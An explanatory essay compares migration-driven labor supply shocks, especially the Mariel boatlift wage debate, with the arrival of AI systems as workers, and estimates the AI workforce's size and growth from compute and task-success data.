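# What Sudden Large Labor Supply Shocks Predict About the Arrival of an AI Workforce

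## Labor supply shocks and why AI is compared to one

A labor supply shock is a sudden change in the amount of labor workers offer in a place, caused by something other than local employers' demand for workers. Most of the well-known cases are migrations. In 1962 hundreds of thousands of settlers left newly independent Algeria for France, in 1980 a large group of Cubans crossed by boat from the port of Mariel to Miami, and in the 1990s large numbers of Soviet Jews moved to Israel. Each time, the receiving labor market grew within months or a few years. The workers already there (incumbents, or "natives" in migration studies) had to compete with the newcomers, work alongside them, or both.

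Since about 2024, some technologists, historians and economists have described AI as a very large group of workers about to arrive. An AI workforce, in this sense, means AI systems doing tasks that employers would otherwise pay people to do. If the comparison is a good one, decades of research on migration are also evidence about AI.

Economists prefer to study sudden, unplanned inflows because the effect of ordinary migration on wages is hard to isolate. People usually move to places where jobs are plentiful and pay is rising, so a city with many newcomers will often have healthy wage growth even if the newcomers did nothing to raise wages. When a war ends or a government opens a port, the timing of the inflow has little to do with how employers in the receiving city are doing, so later changes in wages are more plausibly due to the newcomers.

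### The standard model

*Linking Empirical Evidence to Theory* (Dustmann and Schönberg, 2025) sets out the model behind most research on the subject. The model treats newcomers as a "pure labor supply shock", meaning they add only labor. Their spending does not affect the demand for labor, and firms can buy more equipment but cannot change their technology. Employers combine workers with capital (buildings, machines, software) and compete for staff. Each employer hires until the last worker adds as much to output as that worker costs, so the wage equals the marginal product of labor. If more people share the same capital, each extra person adds less, and the wage falls.

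A common version in symbols is

Y = K^(1/3) L^(2/3)

where Y is output, K is capital and L is labor. The exponents mean that a third of income goes to the owners of capital and two-thirds to workers, which is roughly the split in rich countries. The marginal product of labor, and so the wage, is

w = (2/3) (K/L)^(1/3)

Only the ratio of capital to workers matters here. Suppose an economy starts with 100 units of capital and 100 workers, and the number of workers then rises by 10%.

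| | Capital | Workers | Output | Wage | Return on capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the inflow | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0.667 | 0.333 |
| 10% more workers, same capital | 100 | 110 | 106.6 | 0.646 | 0.355 |
| 10% more workers, 10% more capital | 110 | 110 | 110 | 0.667 | 0.333 |

With capital fixed, the wage falls by about 3.1%. Output rises by 6.6%, and so does the return on each unit of capital, which gives investors a reason to build more. If they build until capital has also grown by 10%, the wage returns to its original level and the economy is 10% larger.

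Most real cases lie between the last two rows. The model covers them with a formula for the inverse labor demand elasticity, which is the percentage change in the wage when total labor supply rises by 1%. Dustmann and Schönberg write it as −αλ/(1 − α + λ), where α is capital's share of income and λ is larger the less capital responds to a higher return. If capital cannot respond at all, λ is infinite and the elasticity is −α, or −1/3 in the example. If investors supply any amount of capital at the going return, λ is zero and the wage does not change. If λ is 1, a 1% higher return brings in 1% more capital, and the 10% inflow lowers the wage by about 1.9%. A forecaster who knows the size of an inflow but has no idea how fast capital will follow can therefore say very little about average wages.

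Incumbents may also respond by leaving work, moving away or retraining. The more readily they do so, the less the wage falls and the more their employment falls. If capital is fixed and incumbents cut their labor supply by 1% for every 1% fall in the wage, a 10% inflow lowers both their pay and their employment by roughly 2.5%. A steady wage is therefore weak evidence that an inflow did no harm, and Dustmann and Schönberg urge researchers to study wages and employment together.

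In the simple model, wages fall most when neither capital nor existing workers adjust. Even then, a 1% inflow of workers can lower the average wage by no more than capital's share of income, or about a third of a percent. Some published estimates of the wage loss are well above that, so the model cannot fully explain those episodes.

### Substitutes and complements

Most of the debate is about differences between workers, which averages hide. Newcomers resemble some incumbents more than others, and the model needs at least two kinds of worker to show why that matters. Something is a substitute for a worker if more of it lowers demand for that worker, and a complement if more of it raises demand. An influx of bookkeepers, for example, lowers bookkeepers' pay but helps managers who need books kept.

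The size of these effects depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily employers can replace one kind of worker with another. At an elasticity of 2, a 1% change in relative pay changes relative employment by 2%. Suppose two groups of workers have equal size and pay, the elasticity between them is 2, and newcomers enlarge only group A, by 10%. Total labor supply rises by about 5%. With capital fixed, the wage in group A falls by about 3.9% and the wage in group B rises by 0.8%. Once capital has caught up, group A's wage is 2.3% below its starting level and group B's is 2.4% above.

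Group B's wage can rise or fall. The inflow leaves less capital per worker, which pushes down everyone's wages, but having more A workers makes each B worker more productive. With capital fixed and a capital share of one-third, the second effect is larger only if the elasticity of substitution between the two groups is below 3. If they are perfect substitutes, everyone's wage falls by 1.6%.

The same division appears in models built for AI. In *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026), wages fall during the transition for workers AI can replace and rise throughout for workers who complement it. In the migration model, a group's pay rises relative to others' as the group becomes scarcer. In the AI model, however, the pay gap between complementary and replaceable workers depends on how productive AI is and on each group's role in producing it, not on the number of people in each group.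 Retraining would therefore help the person who retrains without narrowing the gap for anyone else.

### Natural experiments

Economists long estimated the effect of migration by putting elasticities into a model. That changed in the 1990s, largely because of David Card's 1990 study of the Mariel boatlift, which compared what happened to workers in Miami and in similar cities. The boatlift was a natural experiment, an event that exposes some places or people to a shock for reasons unrelated to their prospects, so that others can serve as a comparison.

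If wages rise by 2% over two years in the receiving city and by 5% in the comparison cities, the inflow's estimated effect is the difference, −3 percentage points. If the newcomers amounted to 10% of the city's employment, that is −0.3% for each 1% of extra labor, a figure that can be compared across studies. Comparing changes instead of levels removes the effect of permanent differences between cities, such as climate or industry mix, but not the effect of a new factory or a local recession that happened to start in the same year. The estimate is valid only if wages in the receiving city and the comparison cities would have grown at the same rate without the newcomers.

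Even a clean comparison measures an effect only for a particular area and period. People leave a small town more easily than a large region, and a wage effect in the town can fade as they leave. Capital also has more time to adjust over six years than over one. Dustmann and Schönberg attribute part of the long disagreement over immigration to studies that estimate different things but treat the results as competing estimates of the same thing.

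Comparisons between groups of workers are especially likely to mislead because they can miss a change in the average wage. In the example above, the gap between groups A and B widens by a little under 5 points whether or not capital adjusts, but the average wage falls in only one of the two cases. A study that compares only A with B would report nearly the same number in both. This matters a good deal for AI because a new model usually becomes available in most cities on the same day, leaving no unaffected cities to use as a comparison group, as studies of Miami could. Researchers have to compare more exposed occupations or firms with less exposed ones (exposure is the share of their activity that AI could affect), so they mostly learn which groups did worse than others.

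### Where the comparison with AI comes from

The best-known image of an AI workforce is the "country of geniuses in a datacenter," a phrase used by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, in an October 2024 essay. *Machines of Loving Grace* describes a system more capable than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, able to use a computer as a remote employee would and to work alone on tasks lasting days or weeks. The computers used to train it could run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, on separate jobs or together.

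The essay was more about medicine, science and poverty than about jobs, but it uses an economist's reasoning. Amodei treats intelligence as a factor of production, like labor or land, and asks what else becomes scarce when intelligence is abundant. For example, an air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots. This is the fixed-capital case again, except that experiments, data and legal procedures may also fail to keep up. In January 2026 Amodei used the image of an imagined country again, this time to warn about national security. The country now had 50 million inhabitants, and Fortune (2026) reported Amodei's view that such AI could exist within one to two years.

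Others have compared AI to a wave of immigration. Tristan Harris, a former Google ethicist who co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, spoke on a podcast in late 2025 of "a flood of millions of new digital immigrants" working for less than the minimum wage. *AI could trigger a global jobs market collapse by 2027* (Angelo, 2026) reports that Harris also called AI "NAFTA 2.0," after the North American trade agreement, with the country of geniuses replacing China as the source of cheap labor. At Davos in January 2026, the historian Yuval Noah Harari told political and business leaders to expect an immigration crisis of AIs that "travel at the speed of light without any need of visas" (World Economic Forum, *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity*, 2026). He said the usual complaints about immigrants (that they take jobs, change the culture and may be disloyal) would all certainly be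 true of AI.

Economists have more often compared AI to a trade shock. The China shock is their name for the lasting job losses that Chinese imports caused in some American manufacturing areas. *AI versus the China Shock*, from the Economic Innovation Group (EIG), defines an "AI shock" as the same thing happening to white-collar workers, though EIG calls it only a potential shock for now. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, accepts the parallel and finds it reassuring. He argues that growth elsewhere in the economy kept national unemployment low after 2001 and will do so again (Apollo, 2026).

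David Autor, one of the economists who named the China shock, rejects the parallel between it and AI. In *‘The gains will be substantial’* (Rogelberg 2026), he points out that American firms experienced Chinese imports as pure competition from rivals selling the same goods for much less, whereas many firms will experience AI as a rise in their own productivity. He still expects AI to displace workers. Migration is a closer analogy in this respect because immigrants, like AI systems, work for the employer, while imports take the employer's customers. The analogy is imperfect because a firm that is slow to adopt AI may lose its customers to a faster one.

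### What there is to forecast

Four outcomes of a labor supply shock matter most. The first is wages, both the average and the gap between workers who resemble the newcomers and workers who complement them. The second is displacement, meaning who loses a job or never gets hired. The third is whether the shock hits some regions harder than others, and the fourth is whether it changes how people vote and what they demand of governments.

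These outcomes need not move together. In *Displacement Is Endogenous*, Fofanah (2026) simulated a labor market in which AI systems apply for jobs alongside people, and unemployment rose more when AI was more expensive. It rose by 4.1 percentage points when AI cost 70% of the human wage, and by 9.2 points when AI cost the same as a person. The larger rise came entirely from reduced hiring, because firms no longer had the savings that had led them to expand. How many people AI displaced depended on how much more customers bought as prices fell, which Fofanah assumed but researchers can measure after a real inflow of workers.

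*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) forecasts without historical evidence, starting from assumptions about what AI will be able to do and working out the consequences up to 2030. In its modest scenario, AI adds a tenth of a percentage point to unemployment; in its extreme one, nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Past labor inflows can provide evidence of how real employers and workers behave after a lot of new labor arrives, though they cannot show which path AI capabilities will take.

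That evidence is hard to apply to AI mainly because AI, unlike a human worker, can be copied. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) notes that one successful AI agent can hold many jobs at once and might come to dominate a market in a way no human worker could. The boats from Mariel carried a fixed number of people, which wages in Miami could not increase. The worked example also takes the 10% as given. With AI, the size of the inflow must itself be explained, because employers can keep adding copies as long as each one earns more than its computing costs and there are chips and electricity to run it.

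## Measuring the size and speed of an AI inflow

Economists describe a human inflow by the number of people who arrived, their share of the labor force, and the time they took to arrive.

| Inflow | Arrivals | Relative size | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mariel boatlift to Miami | about 125,000 | 7% of Miami's labor force | May to September 1980 |
| Repatriates from Algeria to France | 900,000 | 1.6% of France's labor force | 1962 |
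| Soviet Jews to Israel | almost 500,000 | about a tenth of Israel's population | early 1990s |
| Refugees from the Yugoslav wars to several European countries | 250,000 | well under 1% of the population | 1991 to 2001 |

The Miami figures come from *The Impact of the Mariel Boatlift on the Miami Labor Market* (Card 1989, the working-paper version), and the French figures come from *The Impact of the 1962 Repatriates from Algeria* (Hunt 1992). *The Labor Market Consequences of Refugee Supply Shocks* (Borjas and Monras 2016) gives the number of arrivals for the other two rows. The shares in those rows are rough (Israel had a little under five million people when the inflow began).

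Arrivals are a poor measure of added labor. Only about half of the Mariel Cubans settled in Miami, and not all of those looked for work, so Card estimates that the boatlift added about 45,000 people to the city's labor force. Counts also depend on who is included. Hunt counts 900,000 repatriates from Algeria, while Borjas and Monras also include Algerian nationals and get nearly 1.5 million. The relative size of an inflow depends just as much on which labor force it is compared with. The boatlift added 7% to Miami's labor force, a much larger percentage to the city's low-skilled labor force, and almost nothing to the U.S. labor force.

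To compare an AI workforce with past labor supply shocks, a forecaster has to convert computing power into human-equivalent workers, because there are no arrivals to count. One human-equivalent worker is the amount of AI work that matches the work of one full-time person on the tasks AI can do.

### From tokens to workers

In October 2025, the research group Epoch AI made the best-documented attempt to convert AI capacity into an equivalent number of human workers. It divided the number of tokens an AI company can produce in a day by the number a person processes in a working day. A token is a fragment of text averaging about three-quarters of an English word.

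Epoch estimated the first number, for OpenAI's GPT-5, from both hardware and usage. OpenAI had chips equivalent to roughly 480,000 Nvidia H100s (the usual unit for AI hardware) available to run its models, enough for about 10^25 arithmetic operations a day. Each GPT-5 token probably takes 100 to 600 billion operations, which implies between 10 and 100 trillion tokens a day. For the usage estimate, ChatGPT sent about 4 billion messages a day. At 4,000 tokens each, that makes 16 trillion tokens, and adding a quarter for developers who connect to the model directly brings the total to 20 trillion. Epoch combined the two estimates and got a median of 19 trillion.

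It is harder to estimate how many tokens equal a day of human work. People think at around 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens in eight hours, and dividing 19 trillion tokens by 240,000 gives 80 million workers. But a GPT-5 token may accomplish less than a token of human thought, so Epoch also used tests by METR, an organization that times skilled people and AI models on the same software tasks. GPT-5 typically needed 100,000 to 1 million tokens to do an hour of human work. At that rate, an eight-hour day takes 0.8 to 8 million tokens, which lowers the estimate to between 2.4 and 24 million workers.

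Combining both approaches, Epoch estimated 7 million digital workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. The estimate applies only to tasks AI could already do, and Epoch warned against reading it as 7 million jobs that OpenAI could fill. Most of the uncertainty comes from the exchange rate between AI work and human work. An older method, which divides computing power by an estimate of what the human brain uses, gives only about 100,000 workers from the same chips.

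The chip count is easier to update. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had about 1.74 million H100-equivalents in December 2025, and that roughly half of its computing that year went to running models and the rest to research and training. Half of that total is about 870,000 chips for running models, 1.8 times the earlier figure, which raises the median to about 13 million workers. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) projects that OpenAI's computing power will grow about fourfold again during 2026. If half still goes to running models, the median at the end of 2026 is about 50 million workers, with an interval from 3 million to 2 billion. These estimates keep the exchange rate at its GPT-5 level, although newer models can do more and may use more or fewer tokens to do it.

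### How many workers the world's chips could supply

If every AI chip in the world did paid work, we would have a rough ceiling on the size of the AI workforce. By Epoch AI's count, manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Milkweed's *Compute as People* estimates that an H100 can do an hour of expert labor in half an hour on tasks that models already solve. At that rate, 20 million chips would supply 40 million hours of labor every hour. Chips run 168 hours a week, 4.2 times the 40 hours a full-time person works, so they would do the work of 168 million full-time workers.

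Milkweed counted the 4 million chips of late 2024 as 8 million workers, or about 1% of the world's roughly one billion knowledge workers. In that total, each AI worker works around the clock. Counted in 40-hour weeks, the same chips are equivalent to about 34 million workers.

The half-hour figure is calculated from prices rather than measured. Milkweed found that about $6 of AI use at list prices replaced an hour of skilled work in METR's tests, and that $6 was half the hourly price of an H100 on Amazon's cloud. OpenAI pays far less. It reportedly spent $16 billion on computing in 2025, when its fleet averaged around a million H100-equivalents, or roughly $2 per chip-hour. At that price $6 buys three chip-hours, and the ceiling drops from 168 million workers to 28 million. However, list prices include the seller's margin, so the true chip time is probably less than three hours. Epoch's median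 of 7 million workers implies only a fifth of a chip-hour per hour of labor, which would raise the ceiling to about 400 million. The 168 million figure therefore combines an upper bound on how many chips could be at work with a middling guess of what each one can do.

### From capacity to finished work

Most AI chips are used for something other than running an AI workforce. Epoch AI thinks only 12 to 16 million of the 20 million chips were running at the end of 2025, because installation takes months. Some of those are used to recommend videos, choose advertisements, generate images, or support biology and robotics. Five of the largest AI developers together had about 6.1 million chips, and they need many of those to develop their next models.

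The chips that do serve users often produce work that fails. OpenAI has published the most detailed figures on this, about its own researchers and the coding agents they use (an agent is an AI system that carries out a task of many steps by itself). In *Research acceleration* (November 2026) the company estimated how often agents completed tasks with no human help, and EconoTimes, in *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), reported the results:

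| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The averages cover a wide range of success rates. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded on 79% of requests to watch training runs for problems, but on only 25% of requests to write the code that runs finished models for users. OpenAI also cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, so the rise since March may not be purely a gain in ability.

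The next table applies these corrections in turn, using Milkweed's rate of half a chip-hour per hour of labor. The 60% and one-fifth figures are assumptions to illustrate the arithmetic.

| Step | Full-time human-equivalent workers |
|---|---|
| All 20 million chips sold | 168 million |
| 16 million installed and running | 134 million |
| 6.1 million at five large AI developers | 51 million |
| Half of those run models for users | 26 million |
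| Busy 60% of the time (assumed) | 15 million |
| 40% of the work finished without help | 6 million |
| One-fifth of that lost to human supervision (assumed) | 5 million |

The 5 million figure excludes smaller developers and anyone running freely downloadable models. It also gives half-finished tasks no value, which is too strict. *Research acceleration* (September 2026), an earlier OpenAI report in the same series, found that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention. Those tasks still got done, though they took some of a researcher's time.

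The table leaves out task coverage because the range of tasks AI can do limits how much work there is for chips to take over but doesn't reduce what each chip produces. If AI could do a tenth of the world's knowledge work, that would occupy about 100 million full-time workers, so an inflow of 5 million would not reach the limit. In a single occupation, the inflow can reach the limit quickly. Epoch AI's 7 million workers would be less than 1% of knowledge workers worldwide but several hundred times the staff of the leading AI companies, which Epoch puts at around 10,000. The inflow into any one line of work is the smallest of what the chips can supply, what the models can do, and what employers choose to hand over.

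### Copies, hours and tokens

Public estimates of an AI workforce often count the copies a company could run, sometimes multiplied by how fast each one generates text. This measures capacity, like estimating the Mariel inflow from the number of people the boats could hold. The work completed can be much less, because a copy can sit idle, repeat another copy's work or spend a day on a task it never finishes.

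Runtime is a better measure, but it still overstates the inflow. OpenAI reported that by mid-August its research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every day of human labor, equivalent to about three assistants per researcher. Spending gives a much larger number. EconoTimes reported that in October the median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000. At Milkweed's rate of $6 per hour of expert labor, $2,400 a day should buy 400 hours of work, or 50 eight-hour days.

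The researchers themselves appear to value the agents at much less than that. The median researcher said they would give up 40% of the team's headcount to keep the agents. Taken at face value, this means six people with agents are worth ten without, so the agents add about two-thirds of a worker per researcher. The question was hypothetical, and the three figures come from different months, but timing can hardly explain the gap between 50 and two-thirds. Part of the gap must come from failed work, and part from using expensive models on easy jobs. The fixed-capital effect also contributes, since research also needs chips for experiments. Exchange rates taken from tests of self-contained software tasks probably overstate, perhaps by a lot, what the same computing adds to a whole job.

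Token totals also need care because they normally include the tokens a model reads as well as those it writes. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Tsyvinski, 2026) analyzes about two quadrillion tokens of use, which it puts at 2% of the world total. That implies a total of about 100 quadrillion. Dividing this by Epoch's 0.8 to 8 million tokens per working day, at 250 days a year, gives 50 to 500 million years of full-time work. But Epoch counts only the tokens a model writes. In one set of research tasks that Milkweed cites, agents read about 29 million tokens in an eight-hour run and wrote half a million. If that mix were typical, and each run were worth a person's day, 100 quadrillion tokens would amount to only about 14 million years of work.

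It is safer to count finished work and estimate how long a person would have needed to do it. Epoch AI has tried this with software, using three AI models to estimate the human hours each completed code change would have required. Their estimates ranked the changes by size in much the same order, but on the typical change the highest was 2.5 times the lowest. That gap is large by the standards of migration research but much smaller than Epoch's earlier factor of 750.

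### How fast the inflow can grow

Chips and electricity determine how fast the supply of AI labor can grow. The world's stock of AI computing power roughly tripled in 2025, and Epoch AI expects similar growth in 2026. OpenAI's data centers drew 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts two years later. They drew a little over a kilowatt per H100-equivalent. At Milkweed's rate, adding the equivalent of another million full-time workers would take about 120,000 chips and 130 megawatts.

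OpenAI and Anthropic have so far increased their computing power faster than the industry by taking a larger share of its chips. They had perhaps 15 to 20% of the chips in operation at the end of 2025. In Epoch AI's illustration, they would reach about 80% within five years and could then grow only as fast as the industry. The price of an hour of chip time has risen by about 30% in 2026, a sign that supply is tight. Investment in AI chips and data centers is approaching $1 trillion a year, nearly 1% of world output. To keep quadrupling their computing power once they can no longer increase their share, the leading developers would need that investment to more than double every year. Epoch considers this feasible only if AI speeds up economic growth dramatically.

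If the AI workforce triples every year, its yearly inflow would go from smaller than past migrations to larger within a few years. Suppose the table's figure of 5 million workers is correct for the end of 2025, and the number then triples annually along with the chips. The AI workforce would grow from 0.5% of the world's billion knowledge workers to 1.5% by the end of 2026, 4.5% by the end of 2027 and 13.5% by the end of 2028. The 2026 increase, 1 percentage point, would be smaller than the French inflow of 1962. The 2028 increase, 9 percentage points, would be larger than Mariel's 7% and would happen worldwide, although Miami absorbed its inflow in five months instead of twelve. Better success rates or cheaper models would bring these dates forward. If the starting figure is ten times too high, they would come about two years later.

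AI capacity becomes labor supply only when people give it work, which happens much later than a model's release. The amount of work customers give a new model grows over months, and at very different speeds. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of people using OpenAI's agent Codex grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, doubling about every two and a half months. Nearly everyone at OpenAI used it, while adoption elsewhere was lower and more uneven. *The demand for frontier intelligence* (OpenAI, 2026) shows slower growth in business requests to large reasoning models, which companies use for harder problems. These requests tripled in seven months, doubling every four to five months. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* reports that the value of agent use among OpenAI's own researchers, measured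 at list prices, has recently doubled about every month.

These are growth rates of users, requests and spending, so they share the faults of the measures above. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that more than 70% of Codex users in May 2026 asked for at least one task that would take a person over an hour, but a request doesn't show that the task was completed. The gap between OpenAI and its customers is still informative because both could use the same agents. Most of the difference therefore lies in how quickly an organization finds suitable work, checks the results and rearranges jobs around them. A forecaster who dates the shock from a model's release will expect the effects on employment too early in most firms. In the few firms that adopt as fast as OpenAI did, the inflow can be faster than any in the migration record.

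## Wage effects of sudden inflows of workers

Economists have studied wages in Miami after the Mariel boatlift more closely than wages after any other sudden inflow, but they still disagree about the effect. Estimates for the city's least educated men, all from the same government survey, range from no effect to a loss of about 30%. Much of the spread comes from choices about whose wages to measure and which cities to compare with Miami, and researchers who study AI face similar choices.

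### The Mariel boatlift

David Card's 1990 study compared Miami with Atlanta, Los Angeles, Houston and Tampa-St. Petersburg. Card picked these cities because they had large Black and Hispanic populations and because their employment grew at about the same pace as Miami's between 1976 and 1984. Wages of Miami's existing workers changed about as they did in the other four cities, and Card concluded that the Mariel boatlift had not lowered them. For the next 25 years, the study was the standard evidence that a city could take in a large inflow of workers without wages falling.

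Borjas (2017), in *The Wage Impact of the Marielitos*, objected that Card had not followed high school dropouts as a group. About 60% of the Mariel Cubans had not finished high school, compared with about a quarter of Miami's workforce. By Borjas's count, the boatlift increased the city's labor force by 8.4%, the number of dropouts in it by 18.4%, and the number of college graduates by only 3.4%. Dropouts were therefore the workers most likely to earn less if the newcomers lowered anyone's pay.

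Borjas looked at non-Hispanic men aged 25 to 59 without a high school diploma. His data came from the Current Population Survey, which did not yet record where people were born, so he excluded Hispanics as the closest available way to exclude immigrants. He left out women because their share of the workforce was rising at different rates in different cities. Before the boatlift, these men earned about 10% less in Miami than similar men elsewhere in the country. By 1985 they earned about a third less, and by 1990 the gap had returned to its earlier size. High school graduates in Miami saw no unusual change in wages.

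Borjas also objected to Card's comparison cities. Card had chosen them partly because their job growth after 1980 resembled Miami's, but if the boatlift hurt Miami, that criterion would select cities that were struggling for other reasons. In the late 1970s, employment had grown by about 15% in Miami and only 7% in Card's four cities. Borjas preferred a group that had grown about as fast as Miami before the boatlift (Anaheim, Rochester, Nassau-Suffolk and San Jose). He also used a synthetic control, a weighted average of cities that a computer selects to resemble Miami before the shock.

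The table shows his estimates of the wage loss among dropouts up to 1986, converted from logarithms to percentages. The March survey covers earnings from all jobs over the previous year, while the monthly survey covers current earnings from the main job. After 1980, the monthly survey also includes about twice as many Miami dropouts as the March survey.

| Comparison cities | Men, March survey | Men, monthly survey | Men and women, March survey | Men and women, monthly survey |
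|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card's four | −24% | −7% | −17% | −4% |
| Four with similar job growth before 1980 | −30% | −12% | −20% | −7% |
| Four with similar growth in low-skilled jobs | −24% | −8% | −17% | −4% |
| Synthetic control | −29% | −14% | −16% | −7% |
| All 43 other metropolitan areas | −24% | −8% | −17% | −4% |

Changing the comparison cities moves the estimated wage effect by a few points, but changing the source of the wage data cuts it by half or more, and adding women usually reduces it further. Borjas attributes about half of the gap between the two surveys to how they treat time out of work, because the monthly survey misses anyone without a job in the week of the interview.

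The synthetic control also requires judgment, because researchers must choose the characteristics on which the blend of cities should match Miami. When Borjas matched on the share of Cubans instead of Hispanics, the blend changed from mostly Los Angeles and Greensboro to Newark, Greensboro and Tampa. The estimated wage loss for men in the monthly survey rose from 9% to 13%.

Borjas compared Miami with all 123,410 possible groups of four cities. The average wage loss was 25% in the March survey and 8% in the monthly one, and nearly all the March estimates were statistically significant. This is good evidence that the result does not come from cherry-picked cities, but every comparison uses the same Miami men, and the March survey included fewer than 20 of them in a typical year.

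Giovanni Peri and Vasil Yasenov also used a synthetic control but found no wage effect. They enlarged the sample by including women, non-Cuban Hispanics and workers as young as 16. Borjas replied that most 16-to-18-year-olds without a diploma are still in school, and that about half of the added Hispanics were immigrants who had arrived in the 1980s and usually earned low pay. A sample limited to the workers most likely to lose is very small, which makes its estimates less stable. Widening it makes them more stable but dilutes any loss by including people who never competed with the newcomers.

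### Who was in the sample

Michael Clemens and Jennifer Hunt found that the share of Black men in the March sample of Miami dropouts rose sharply at about the time of the boatlift, for unrelated reasons. Black dropouts earned less than others, so the average wage in the sample would have fallen even if nobody's pay had changed. For example, if Black men earned 30% less, a rise in their share from 36% to 63% would lower the average by about 9%.

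In a post for the Center for Global Development (CGD), Clemens reran Borjas's calculations with three versions of a correction for the racial pay gap. Assuming the same gap in every city removes about a third of the wage loss, and letting the gap differ between cities removes more than half. Letting it also differ for dropouts removes the whole loss relative to Card's comparison cities. Relative to Borjas's comparison cities, a loss of 5 to 8% remains, but the data are too noisy to distinguish it from zero. Clemens also found that the boatlift appeared to reduce the years of schooling of Miami's dropouts. The boatlift could not have reduced the schooling of people over 25, so the survey must have started reaching a poorer group.

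Borjas (2019) answered in a second article, also called *The Wage Impact of the Marielitos*. The Black share of the sample jumped from 36% to 63% between the 1978 and 1979 earnings data, before the first boat arrived. It then stayed between 63 and 67% until 1983, while the sample's average wage fell by 37%. When Borjas dropped the data from before 1979, the estimated loss for 1984 to 1986, relative to all other cities, stayed at about 32%.

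He also argued that the most flexible correction removes the effect it should measure. More than half of Miami's non-Hispanic dropouts were Black. If the newcomers competed mainly with Black dropouts, the boatlift widened the racial pay gap, and adjusting for that widening hides the harm. Clemens accepts that this is possible but thinks it unlikely that the whole effect fell on one racial group.

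Borjas has the better argument about timing up to 1983, but it rests on 17 men in the first of those years and 18 in the last. The Black share also rose again to 91% in 1984, just as the deepest part of the slump began. The monthly data are erratic too. The average wage of dropouts was back at its 1979 level in 1985 (26 men) and about 20% lower in 1986 (36 men).

In the simple model from the first section, if dropouts earned a fifth of all wages in Miami and the elasticity of substitution between them and other workers was 2, the boatlift would lower dropouts' pay by about 7% with capital fixed. A loss of 24% would require an elasticity of about 0.4, which means employers could hardly have replaced dropouts with other workers. That is hard to believe, because many high school graduates could do the same jobs. The monthly estimates are therefore more plausible than the March ones, though neither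 set rules out a zero effect once the corrections for race go far enough.

The boatlift coincided with other shocks to Miami. Riots killed 18 people within a month of the first arrivals, and the drug trade grew quickly. Borjas also concedes that, in theory, the largest wage loss should come right after the inflow, not five years later. Evidence from outside the wage surveys may help more than reanalyzing the same small sample of men. Borjas notes that help-wanted advertisements in the Miami Herald fell considerably after the boatlift relative to those in other cities, but fewer vacancies don't necessarily mean lower pay.

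### Three designs and what they measure

The Mariel studies at least address roughly the same question, unlike immigration research in general. Dustmann and Schönberg sort studies of immigration into three designs. A pure spatial design compares regions that received many newcomers with regions that received few. A mixture design compares skill groups within each region. A national skill-cell design compares groups of workers across the whole country, usually sorted by education and experience.

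The two-group example from the first section shows how much the answers can differ. Newcomers enlarge group A by 10%, which raises total labor supply by 5%, while capital stays fixed.

| What the researcher compares | Wage effect | Effect per 1% inflow |
|---|---|---|
| Average wage in the receiving region and elsewhere | −1.6% | −0.3% (inflow as a share of all workers) |
| Group A's wage in the receiving region and elsewhere | −3.9% | −0.8% (inflow as a share of all workers) |
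| Group A and group B within the region | −4.7% | −0.5% (inflow as a share of group A) |
| Group A and group B nationally, if the inflow is nationwide | −4.7% | −0.5% (inflow as a share of group A) |

All four rows are correct descriptions of the same event.

Regional comparisons are unreliable when newcomers choose booming cities, or when existing workers leave and spread the effect to places the researcher counts as unaffected. They also miss effects that occur everywhere at once. Wilson and Zhou (2026) note in *The Impacts of Unauthorized Immigration on U.S. Labor and Housing Markets* that the local effects in studies like theirs may differ from the national ones for this reason.

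A mixture design removes any boom or slump that affects the whole region equally, but it also removes the newcomers' effect on average wages. The national design avoids the problem of people moving between cities, since a worker who leaves Miami for Atlanta stays in the same national group. In its best-known example, a 2003 study, Borjas found that when a group was 1% larger, its members earned about 0.3 to 0.4% less. He had to assume that immigrants did not favor occupations or skill groups whose pay was already rising, and workers who retrain or change occupation can still move between the groups being compared.

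Both designs that use skill groups sort newcomers by education, which can put them in the wrong group because immigrants often take jobs below their qualifications. An engineer who drives a taxi competes with taxi drivers, but the researcher counts that person as an engineer. Forecasters could easily make the same mistake with AI. A model that passes a bar exam may be used mostly for tasks that firms used to give to paralegals, and a forecaster who classed it as a lawyer would look for the wage loss in the wrong occupation.

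### The range of estimates

In the studies that Dustmann and Schönberg tabulate, the effects of a one-percentage-point inflow on native wages range from about −0.95% to slightly above zero. In the studies that find a loss, the inverse labor demand elasticities range from −0.78 to −1.8.

The two ranges differ because the wage effect is the wage change per percentage point of newcomers, while the elasticity is the wage change per 1% change in total employment. The change in total employment is the number of newcomers minus any incumbents who stop working. Suppose an inflow of 1% lowers wages by 0.2%, and incumbents equal to 0.8% of the workforce lose or leave their jobs. Total employment rises by only 0.2%, so the elasticity is −1 although the wage effect is only −0.2. Something similar happened in German towns near the Czech border in 1991, where native employment fell much more than pay.

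A forecaster who multiplied an elasticity of −1 from such a study by the number of newcomers would predict a wage loss five times too large. The elasticity is also unstable when employment hardly changes. In the example, it would double to −2 if incumbents' employment losses were 0.9% instead of 0.8%.

Even the smallest of these elasticities is more than twice the simple model's limit of about a third of a percent. That limit applies to average wages but not to the wages of a single group, because dropouts can lose while others gain. It therefore does not apply to the Mariel estimates, from which Borjas derives an elasticity of −0.5 to −1.5, or to some of the others he cites, such as −0.7 from migration during the Mexican peso crisis. When an elasticity for average wages exceeds the limit, either the model omits something important or the study mismeasured the change in wages or employment.

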